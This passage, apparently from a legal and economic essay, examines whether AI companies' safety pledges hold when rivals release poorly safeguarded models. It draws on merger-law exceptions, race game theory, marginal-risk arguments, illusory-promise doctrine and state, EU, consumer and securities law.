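A numerical threshold is easy to check, but it can produce the wrong result. A clause that released the buyer after a 30 percent fall in quarterly earnings would have let Tyson leave because of one bad quarter. It would also have bound the buyer of a business whose earnings had fallen 25 percent and would never recover. Choi and Triantis argue that a vague term can do better, because the expense of a lawsuit reveals what the seller knows.

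Suppose a buyer claims a material adverse effect (MAE) and refuses to close. The seller would gain $50 million if it sued and won, and the court reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time. Before legal fees, suing would gain an average of $40 million for a seller whose business is sound, but only $10 million for one whose business is badly and lastingly damaged, since that seller wins only if the court makes a mistake.

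| Cost of suing | Seller of a sound business | Seller of a damaged business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Sues | Sues | The court has to sort good claims from bad |
| $20 million | Sues | Gives up | Only the seller with a good claim goes to court |
| $45 million | Gives up | Gives up | The buyer can leave whenever it likes |

In the middle row, the seller's willingness to sue is evidence that the business is sound, so the whole process is more accurate than the judge alone. It can also help the parties renegotiate, because under a vague clause only the seller of a sound business can credibly threaten to sue. Under a numerical trigger, sellers of sound and damaged businesses would both offer the same discount to save the deal, and the buyer couldn't tell them apart.

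The argument assumes that the seller pays for the lawsuit before knowing the result, that the cost falls within a certain range (between $10 million and $40 million in this example), and that the court does better than chance. If the court were right only half the time, either seller could expect to gain $25 million before costs, so suing would reveal nothing.

### Applying these rules to a safety pledge

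The AI company in the earlier example wants to skip its tests after a rival's unprotected release because waiting would cost it $200 million. Under the logic of an MAE clause, this loss would be irrelevant, because the clause covers damage to the target, not the buyer. Tyson could not have used its own struggling chicken business as grounds for leaving the IBP deal.

In a safety pledge, the closest equivalent to the target is the protection that the tests give the public. An exception modelled on an MAE clause would therefore apply only if the tests had lost most of their protective value, and for a long time. A release that the rival quickly repaired would be too brief a problem to qualify, unless people had already downloaded the model. Even if the company's own losses counted, $200 million would be only 0.2 percent of a $100 billion company's value, compared with the 21 percent in *Akorn*.

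Merger-style carve-outs would make the exception narrower still. An unprotected release by one developer makes every other developer's tests less useful, so it resembles a risk to the whole industry, such as a recession, more than a risk to one company, such as a failed factory inspection. In a merger, the buyer would have to bear that industry-wide risk. OpenAI's section 4.3 does nearly the opposite, since another developer's careless conduct triggers the exception.

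One reason not to copy the merger rule completely is that a seller gets its money when a buyer completes a purchase during a recession, but hardly anyone gains when the company runs tests that no longer protect anyone. The rule is more persuasive when the rival's release has only reduced the value of the tests. It is most persuasive for ordinary commercial pressure, because faster competitors and impatient investors trouble every developer, and a company can expect both when it makes its pledge.

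The Sallie Mae merger dispute suggests how to treat dangers that an AI company already knew about when it made its pledge. If three careless rivals were on the market at the time, the company presumably thought the tests it promised were worthwhile despite them. A fourth rival should free the company from its pledge only if that rival makes a large difference by itself. Unless the pledge states a baseline, the company could justify dropping it by adding up the effects of all four.

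The judge in *Hexion* also made the party that wanted to leave prove its case, whether the clause was written as a condition or an exception, so doubt counted against leaving. OpenAI's confirmation requirement does the same, whereas under Anthropic's Appendix A, doubt about competitors removes the duty to delay. The *Hexion* rule would not change this, since it gives way to clear language, but it shows that experienced judges by default put the burden of proof on the party that wants to leave.

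The prevention doctrine would apply if the company had contributed to its rival's release, for example by licensing its model to the rival or storing the weights so carelessly that the rival stole them. The company should not then be able to cite the release as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, but Section 4.3 does not rule this out. *Hexion* suggests a similar rule for evidence, because a consultant hired to conclude that a rival's safeguards are poor has not confirmed that they are.

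### Without a seller or a judge

Merger law relies on the other party wanting the deal to close. DecoPac's sellers had $550 million at stake, enough to justify taking Kohlberg to court. Most of the people a safety pledge protects have no relationship with the company, and each has very little reason or ability to enforce the pledge. AB Stable could have asked its buyer for permission to close hotels in an emergency, but an AI company usually has nobody who can consent on the public's behalf.

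The incentive argument is also weaker for AI pledges because they have no seller. In a merger, the threat of cancellation gives the seller a reason to look after the business. When an AI company suspends its safeguards, the people who lose protection did nothing to cause the problem, so losing it doesn't discipline them.

The argument for vague wording in merger contracts applies least well to voluntary AI pledges. Under section 4.3, OpenAI has to decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" and whether relaxing its own would "meaningfully" increase the risk. A critic who disagrees can publish a complaint at almost no cost, so the complaint doesn't signal good evidence the way an expensive lawsuit might. Courts don't normally rule on such complaints, although California's law could give judges some role.

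A numerical trigger would sometimes release a company from its pledge when it should not, or hold the company to a pledge that no longer served its purpose. For example, a rule based on how often testers get past a rival's safeguards could miss a rare but catastrophic failure. But outsiders could repeat the test and check whether the company had met the rule. If a pledge is vague and the company decides what it means, outsiders get neither the accuracy a court might provide nor the certainty of a number.

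## Does a clause triggered by rivals slow a race or spread it?

The best argument for a competitor clause, meaning an exception or condition in a safety pledge that is triggered by rivals' conduct, is that it might change what other AI developers do. If rivals know that a company will stay careful only while they do, they have a reason to be careful. But the same clause may let one careless developer weaken everyone else's safeguards.

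### When restraint is safe to offer

A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful developer, as METR argued in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that fixed safety standards could handicap the developers that follow them and may be unsustainable without industry-wide or international rules.

Suppose two companies, A and B, decide each quarter whether to race or to hold back until safety research catches up. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, with A's value first. Each company does best if both hold back, because a race might end in a disaster that ruins them.

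| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A promises to hold back whatever B does, it gets 4 if B holds back and 0 if B races. By racing, A would get 3 or 2 in the same two cases, so the unconditional promise is worth making only if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If A instead promises to hold back only while B does, it gets 4 or 2, which is at least as good as racing in both cases. A doesn't have to trust B, as long as it can see what B is doing and respond in time.

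Suppose a company that races while the other holds back gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it would dominate the market. A's conditional promise still gets it 4 if B holds back and 2 if B races, but racing gets it 5 or 2, so A would prefer to race while B holds back.

Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game theory tests for AI systems, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional promise to share a testing method may therefore be easier to sustain than one to delay a model.

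In the second situation, a condition in A's pledge alone is not enough. If B has promised to hold back unconditionally, A can race and collect 5 a quarter. If B's pledge is conditional too, B will start racing once it notices A racing, so A has to choose between 4 a quarter if both hold back and 2 if both race. This deters A only if B notices soon enough. Over three years, holding back is worth 48 to A, but racing in secret is worth more if B takes longer than eight quarters to find out. If the race will be over in one year, A only needs to hide for three quarters to come out ahead.

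### Promises to match a rival's price

Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, analysed the same problem in commerce. Two firms each earn 100 if both charge a high price and 70 if both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 140 and its rival loses 10, so both are tempted to cut. A penalty of 50 for undercutting would reduce the 140 to 90, and neither firm would gain by cutting its price.

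Firms can get a similar result from contracts with their customers. Under a meet-or-release clause, a supplier must either match a lower price that a customer finds elsewhere or let the customer go. The customer has to report the rival's offer to benefit from it, so the supplier learns about secret discounts immediately.

A stricter version requires the supplier to match every lower price, without the option to release the customer instead. Rivals can't win its customers by undercutting, so they have little reason to try. The supplier can also safely raise its price first, because its customers automatically pay the rival's lower price until the rival raises its own.

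A promise to match rivals' price cuts can therefore prevent a price war, even though it seems to invite one. A competitor clause might similarly discourage companies from cutting safety measures. If B knows that A will drop its thirty days of outside testing as soon as B does, B can't gain a month's lead by skipping its own tests.

The comparison with price matching has limits. Matching a price cut reliably hurts the firm that made it. A's decision to skip its tests would hurt a close commercial rival, but it might not matter to a developer that is far behind or gives its models away, and threatening that developer won't make it more careful. Customers also report lower prices because doing so saves them money, while few people outside a company could report that it had secretly skipped a test.

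The larger difference is that if the threat fails, a price war at least gives customers lower prices, while a race to cut safeguards exposes the public to two poorly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's exception is optional, so it deters rivals less than an automatic one would, but it is safer if deterrence fails because OpenAI can still keep its safeguards.

### What models of AI races show

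*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Suppose racing makes a firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year, a racing rival takes 10 points off that growth, and safety research advances half as fast as a firm can race. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, the model's formulas give these results for two firms that start level:

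| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Both race, and permanent restraint is not stable |
| 5 to 10 percent | Both racing and both keeping pace with safety research are stable |
| Above 10 percent | Keeping pace is stable, but always racing is not |

When the risk of disaster is below 5 percent, a competitor clause wouldn't help, because both firms would rather race together than hold back together. Racing together makes their profits grow 5 percentage points faster, and they accept the risk for that gain. In the model, the only cost of a disaster is the firms' own lost profits. Firms that gave any weight to the harm to other people would hold back at lower levels of risk.

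A clause matters most in the middle row, where what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. One rule that can sustain restraint there is for each firm to keep pace with safety research as long as its rival does, and to race forever after any departure. This rule is essentially a very harsh competitor clause that neither firm ever invokes if it works.

Hidden progress can undermine this rule, because a firm that cheats may build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a yearly risk of 5.5 percent and a discount rate of 12 percent, firms can sustain restraint if they detect cheating within about 17 months. If growth, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, they would have to detect it in less than eight weeks. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from agreeing to reveal their progress before they deploy a model.

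*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which neither firm can restart once it stops. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, a preference that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expressed in January 2026. If each can see immediately when the other stops, a firm can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow.

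If the news travels more slowly, each company would rather wait to stop until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Two companies that each promised to stop "once our rival has stopped" could therefore both keep going without breaking their promises. A promise to hold back "unless our rival races" avoids this deadlock, because both companies start by holding back.

The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can at first make early stopping harder, because firms lose less by waiting for proof, but very fast detection makes early stopping stable again.

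### Carelessness can spread without a clause

People don't always behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a simple race. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

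Participants in the 60 and 90 percent groups made unsafe choices about equally often. Their opponents' choices mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, which covered 338 participants, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on the effect of falling behind was weaker and depended partly on whether the analysis accounted for players' first choices.

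These results came from exploratory analyses, after the data didn't support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The players also weren't running companies. Still, the experiment suggests that carelessness can spread even when no clause permits it, so removing competitor clauses wouldn't necessarily stop it.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the best strategy was to start safely and then respond to the opponent's choices. At 60 percent it was to start unsafely and then respond, and at 10 percent it was always to be unsafe. Always developing safely was not the best strategy at any of the three levels.

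A good competitor clause resembles the strategy that won when the risk was 90 percent. But in this game, the careless player bore the risk. An AI company whose model helped someone start a pandemic would bear only a small part of the harm, so its incentives might be closer to those of a player facing the 10 percent risk.

### When weaker safeguards add no risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly justified their exceptions with a different argument, based on marginal risk. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, they argue, weakening their own safeguards may add little to the total risk.

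In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks explicitly or implicitly judged their own risk against that of competitors. They note that this is unusual in other industries. An airline, for example, probably could not persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

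To use the argument properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the total risk. It can easily get the first two wrong, because the rival may have exaggerated its model's abilities, kept some safeguards secret, or used different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and that commercial pressure may bias their judgment.

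Even a company with perfect information about the rival could get the third wrong. For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only under conditions such as these:

- attackers know that the less protected model exists and can help them;
- they can easily switch to it;
- they gain nothing from using two poorly protected models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist might use a famous model because they have never heard of a more capable but obscure one. Two models with different strengths might also help someone more than either could alone.

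Suppose three equally capable models each face 100 attempts at misuse. Two block 95 percent of attempts and the third blocks 50 percent, so 60 attempts succeed in total. The two careful companies then lower their safeguards until each blocks only 51 percent. If nobody switches models, 148 attempts now succeed.

| Attackers who switch from the two careful companies to the weakest model | Successes before | Successes after | Increase |
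|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 148 | 88 |
| Half | 105 | 149 | 44 |
| All | 150 | 150 | 0 |

If every attacker uses the model with the weakest safeguards, the careful companies' safeguards make no difference. But even if nine attackers in ten switch to that model, lowering the careful companies' safeguards lets about nine more attempts succeed. Any one of those could be a catastrophe if the attackers want to make a biological weapon.

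At 51 percent, both companies would still be more protective than the careless rival, as OpenAI's exception requires. A company could conclude that it had also met the rule on overall risk if it wrongly assumed that every attacker would switch.

The marginal risk argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the number of people it harms depends on how many use it. A second model that gives such advice puts its own users at risk too. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. Together, they pose roughly twice the risk of one. If both escaped, they might also make each other more dangerous.

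Williams and colleagues also compare this reasoning to a defence in asbestos cases. In their example, a miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each owner could argue that the miner would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The comparison isn't a full legal analysis, but it shows how a group can cause serious harm together even though each member correctly claims to have made no difference alone.

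### How one careless release becomes many

A competitor clause can let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies block 95 percent of misuse attempts and a sixth releases a model that blocks 50 percent. The first company cites that release and drops to 51 percent. The second cites the first and drops to 52 percent. If the others follow, all five may end up blocking little more than half the attempts, although each blocks more than the developer it cited.

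Differences between companies' rules can also lead one company to weaken its safeguards in response to another. Under its framework, Meta weighs the benefits of a release as well as its dangers for models below the highest risk level. Williams and colleagues point out that this might lead Meta to release a useful model with weaker safeguards. Another company might then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, even if its own model had fewer benefits.

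A company is much more likely to be able to invoke its clause if one careless rival is enough than if several are required. If each of five rivals has an independent 10 percent chance of making a careless release this year, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent, and the chance that three or more will is less than 1 percent. One careless rival close to the frontier is enough to end Anthropic's duty to match careful ones. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind removed its broad clause about rivals' protocols in September 2025, but may still adjust its security levels if similar public models have weaker security.

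Standards can also decline gradually, without any obviously careless release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Suppose five companies each make two decisions a year, and each decision raises the total risk by 2 percent. After three years, the total risk is 81 percent higher, although each company could honestly say that none of its decisions had made much difference.

Comparing new models with the situation on a fixed date would show the increase. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline doesn't account for other changes in the world, some unrelated to AI. The comparison therefore needs careful interpretation, but moving the baseline after every release would hide the increase completely.

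### False alarms

A company may also respond to a rival's carelessness when it only mistakenly believes the rival was careless. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit production and keep prices high. A fall in the market price might mean that a member has cheated, or only that demand is weak. If members ignored every fall, cheating would be profitable, so they respond to a large enough fall with a temporary price war, even if nobody has cheated.

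Suppose AI companies are all holding back, but each quarter there is a 5 percent chance that one of them wrongly concludes that another is racing. If one mistake ends their cooperation permanently, the cooperation has a 54 percent chance of lasting three years. If four companies each make independent mistakes at that rate, the chance falls to 9 percent.

A temporary response does less damage. If the companies raced for three quarters after each false alarm and then held back again, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would still leave them holding back 87 percent of the time in the long run. But the response has to last long enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a cheat gains 1 per quarter by racing alone, and each company loses 2 per quarter when both race. Suppose real cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 25 percent. A cheat would then lose about 0.7 on average from a two-quarter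 response, too little to deter it, and slightly more than 1 from a three-quarter response, just enough to deter it.

Because OpenAI's exception has no end date, one mistake could leave its safeguards weaker indefinitely. The confirmation requirement should make false alarms rarer, but it could also delay OpenAI's response to a careless rival. For Anthropic, doubt about its rivals can be enough to remove its duties to delay, even without a false alarm.

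## Does a pledge bind if its author judges the exception or can rewrite the text?

In contract law, a promise is illusory if its wording leaves the person making it entirely free to choose whether to keep it. Courts won't enforce such a promise, because that person hasn't agreed to do anything. AI safety pledges can come close to this, since the company usually decides whether an exception applies and can also change the text.

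### Promises that leave the choice open

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a promise in section 2 as an intention expressed in a way that justifies someone else in believing that the speaker has made a commitment. "We will test this model for thirty days if we still want to" is not a promise under this definition, because it commits the speaker to nothing.

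Section 77 covers promises that let the speaker choose between several actions. Such a promise counts as part of a bargain only if each action would have been worth bargaining for, or if outside events might remove the worthless options before the speaker chooses. A company that promises a customer either thirty or ten days of testing must provide at least ten, but a promise of either thirty days or none guarantees the customer nothing, because the company can choose none.

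A pledge to test models unless a rival releases an untested one still commits the company to something, because the company can't control whether a rival does this and has to keep testing until one does. The pledge may be weak if such a release is likely. It becomes illusory if the company may declare, for any reason it likes, that a rival's model triggers the exception.

The commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy vary in strength. The company promises that it "will delay" its most capable models if it has a clear lead. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments", so they are statements of intention. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision open.

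Loose wording is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores measure only the companies' written promises, so a company with a low score could still be careful in practice.

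### Good faith as a limit on judgment

Courts often enforce a promise that seems to leave too much to one party's judgment. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, but the deal depended on a property firm finding "leases satisfactory to the purchaser". The landowner backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since the developer could always say he was dissatisfied.

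The California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the developer had to judge the leases in good faith, so he couldn't reject them merely because he had changed his mind about the land. This duty was enough of a commitment to bind both sides.

The court distinguished two tests. If a contract concerns commercial value or whether a machine works, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, honest dissatisfaction is enough. The court applied the second test because so many factors go into judging a lease.

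OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could fall under either test. A court could judge objectively whether a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, much as it would judge whether a machine works. But whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on many factors, as the quality of a lease does, so a court might ask only whether OpenAI honestly believed that it was. OpenAI could then be badly wrong and still keep its promise, but it would break the promise if its leaders thought the safeguards inadequate and approved the release anyway to meet a launch date.

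Outsiders would need internal records to prove this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

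Courts also have less reason to make a public pledge enforceable by reading a duty of good faith into it. They do this for a contract like the developer's partly because both sides evidently meant to make a deal. The public usually gives an AI company nothing in return for its pledge, so the pledge may not be a contract.

### A security exception that states wanted to judge alone

A self-judging clause is an exception that lets the party that benefits from it decide when it applies. Article XXI of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, looks like one. It lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

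Governments disagreed for decades about whether anyone could review a country's use of this exception. A World Trade Organization panel gave the first ruling in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to examine its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also considered the exception self-judging.

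The panel held that it could review Russia's decision, but it didn't examine every part equally closely:

- Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel.
- Russia could decide what its essential security interests were, but had to do so in good faith.
- Russia could also decide what was necessary, as long as its measures were plausibly connected to those interests.

Russia won the case. The panel relied partly on public evidence, such as a United Nations resolution, to find that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014. It also held that a country has to explain its security interests more specifically the further the emergency is from armed conflict.

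The same approach would limit an AI company's judgment without removing it. A reviewer could independently decide whether a rival has released a model without comparable safeguards, since that is mostly a question of fact. A reviewer could also examine the "clear evidence" on which Anthropic's duty to delay as the leader depends. But that duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a reviewer might ask only whether that belief was honest and plausible. By the panel's reasoning, a company that relied on rumours would have to explain itself in more detail than one whose rival had published a dangerous model for anyone to download.

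Review matters only if the parties accept it. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' use of the Article XXI security exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear appeals. An AI company that judges its own exception is even less constrained, because most pledges give no panel the power to review its decision.

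### The power to rewrite the promise

A company's power to amend its own pledge is the widest exception because the company can use it without meeting any condition. American courts have examined a similar power in disputes about arbitration. Many employers require workers to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court, promise to do the same themselves, and reserve the right to change the rules.

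In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court considered an arbitration programme that Halliburton had announced to its workers in late 1997. James Myers, an employee who later sued over a demotion, argued that Halliburton's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could change or end the programme.

The court upheld Halliburton's promise to arbitrate because the programme limited the company's power to amend or end it. An amendment could not affect a dispute that Halliburton already knew about. The company also had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme, and would still have to arbitrate any dispute that had arisen before it ended.

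*Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012) had the opposite outcome. John Carey, a former employee, sued the gym chain over unpaid overtime. Its handbook required arbitration but let the company revise the terms. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, found that the company could change the terms during a dispute and apply the change to that dispute. The court held that this made the company's promise to arbitrate illusory, so Carey could go to court.

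Suppose an AI company has promised thirty days of outside testing and wants to stop after ten. Whether the pledge still binds it depends on the limits on its power to amend the pledge.

| Limit on amendments | What the company can do on day ten |
|---|---|
| None | Change the requirement to ten days and release the model that afternoon |
| Ten days' notice | Announce the change and release the model on day twenty |
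| No effect on models already in testing | Shorten the tests for its next model, but finish all thirty days for this one |
| Both | The same, and the shorter tests can't begin until ten days after the announcement |

In this example, the limit on retroactive changes protects the public more than the notice requirement does, because a company could give notice as soon as it expected trouble. Notice is more useful for later models, since it gives employees, customers and governments time to object.

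Anthropic's policy has neither of Halliburton's limits. Once the board has approved a change, Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and list the differences in a change log. It could therefore publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day, even for a model it had trained under the stricter rule.

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, two of them 27 days after the previous version. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports. Other changes loosened it. In July, Anthropic began requiring that at least 200 employees receive completely unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

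The board's approval is a real check, though it may be a slow one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. Trustees who opposed a change could replace the directors who had approved it. But the policy requires only that the board consult the trustees, so they cannot directly veto a change.

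Companies have good reasons to want to amend their pledges. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong ability, and Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". Halliburton's programme shows that a company can keep this flexibility without being able to rewrite the rules for a case it is already deciding.

Reputation can still deter a company from rewriting its pledge, but only if outsiders notice the change and can tell why the company made it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic's change log therefore has some value, even though the company has broad power to amend its pledge.

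### State laws in California and New York

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

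The law requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and other topics, but it lets the developer choose the content and sets no minimum standard for safeguards. If the developer's framework contained an exception triggered by a rival's conduct, using that exception properly would not violate the framework.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law). The law doesn't define that phrase, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it doesn't require the justification to be good. A company might try to weaken a rule, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that the company must follow the published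 text until it publishes a new one. That seems the better reading, but the law isn't explicit.

Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. That is fair as a claim about quiet abandonment, but a developer can still abandon a commitment if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the running example, thirty days of testing would cost the company $200 million in sales, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.5 percent of what it saved by breaking its promise. Even if a court counted each day as a separate violation, the total would be at most $30 million. A public lawsuit might hurt the company more than the penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and vague wording makes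 any violation harder to prove.

California's law is stricter than many competitor clauses in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A model that repeats a dangerous recipe from a library book doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law. If the recipe is available only from a rival's model, the exclusion doesn't apply, so one company's carelessness doesn't narrow the definition for others.

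New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to follow their frameworks, review them annually and publish a justification for material changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General can seek these penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules, so it could clarify points that California's law leaves open.

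### The European code and its larger fines

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign it.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write and implement a framework and to assess it at least once a year. When they change it, they must record how and why in a change log and give the European AI Office the update within five business days. An official therefore sees the full text soon after each change, which neither state law guarantees.

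The European Commission can fine a developer that violates the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, three times what the company in the example would save by skipping its tests. The Commission might impose a much smaller fine, and breaking a promise in a framework doesn't automatically violate the Act. But the European fine is the only one of the three that could plausibly exceed the profit from breaking a major safety promise.

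### Misleading customers and investors

Consumer-protection and securities laws can apply if a company misleads people about its safety framework, even though they don't require it to have one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency has often applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy policies, which, like AI safety pledges, are public promises that companies write themselves.

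The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, involved a rewritten promise. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, but rented it out anyway. It then changed its policy to permit the practice. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information the company had already collected. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data.

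An AI company that promised safeguards and secretly omitted them could face a similar claim, but the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That would be easier to show for a hospital that chose a model because of its security than for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. The agency usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation of this general rule. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company then risks a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. State consumer laws may add penalties.

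Securities law lets people who buy a company's shares sue over false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. If the claim is in a registration statement such as Anthropic's, they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Courts are less willing to act on vague claims that a company takes safety seriously, because they assume investors give such claims little weight.

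A company can reduce its legal risk by describing the weaknesses of its pledge. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks to investors. One risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. After such a warning, an investor would struggle to claim that the company had promised its safety measures would always keep up. The warning would protect the company less if the problem had already occurred. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

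The larger limitation is that investors can recover only their own losses. If a company broke its pledge and its share price rose because it beat a rival to market, its shareholders would have no losses to recover, however much danger the public faced. They might have a claim if an accident later exposed the broken pledge and the share price fell.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so the public cannot. For a listed company, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

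### The duties compared

| Law | Following the framework | Changing and justifying it | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Required | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Required | Publish the new text and a justification after a material change | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
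| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories agree to implement it | Record how and why it changed, and notify the AI Office within five business days | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act |
| Consumer-deception law | No general duty, but the company must not mislead customers about it | No set procedure, but weakening a promise retroactively may be unfair | Usually an FTC order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of the order |
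| Securities law | No general duty, but the company must not mislead investors about it | No set procedure, but statements to investors must remain accurate when the company makes them | Damages for investors' losses, and penalties from the securities regulator |

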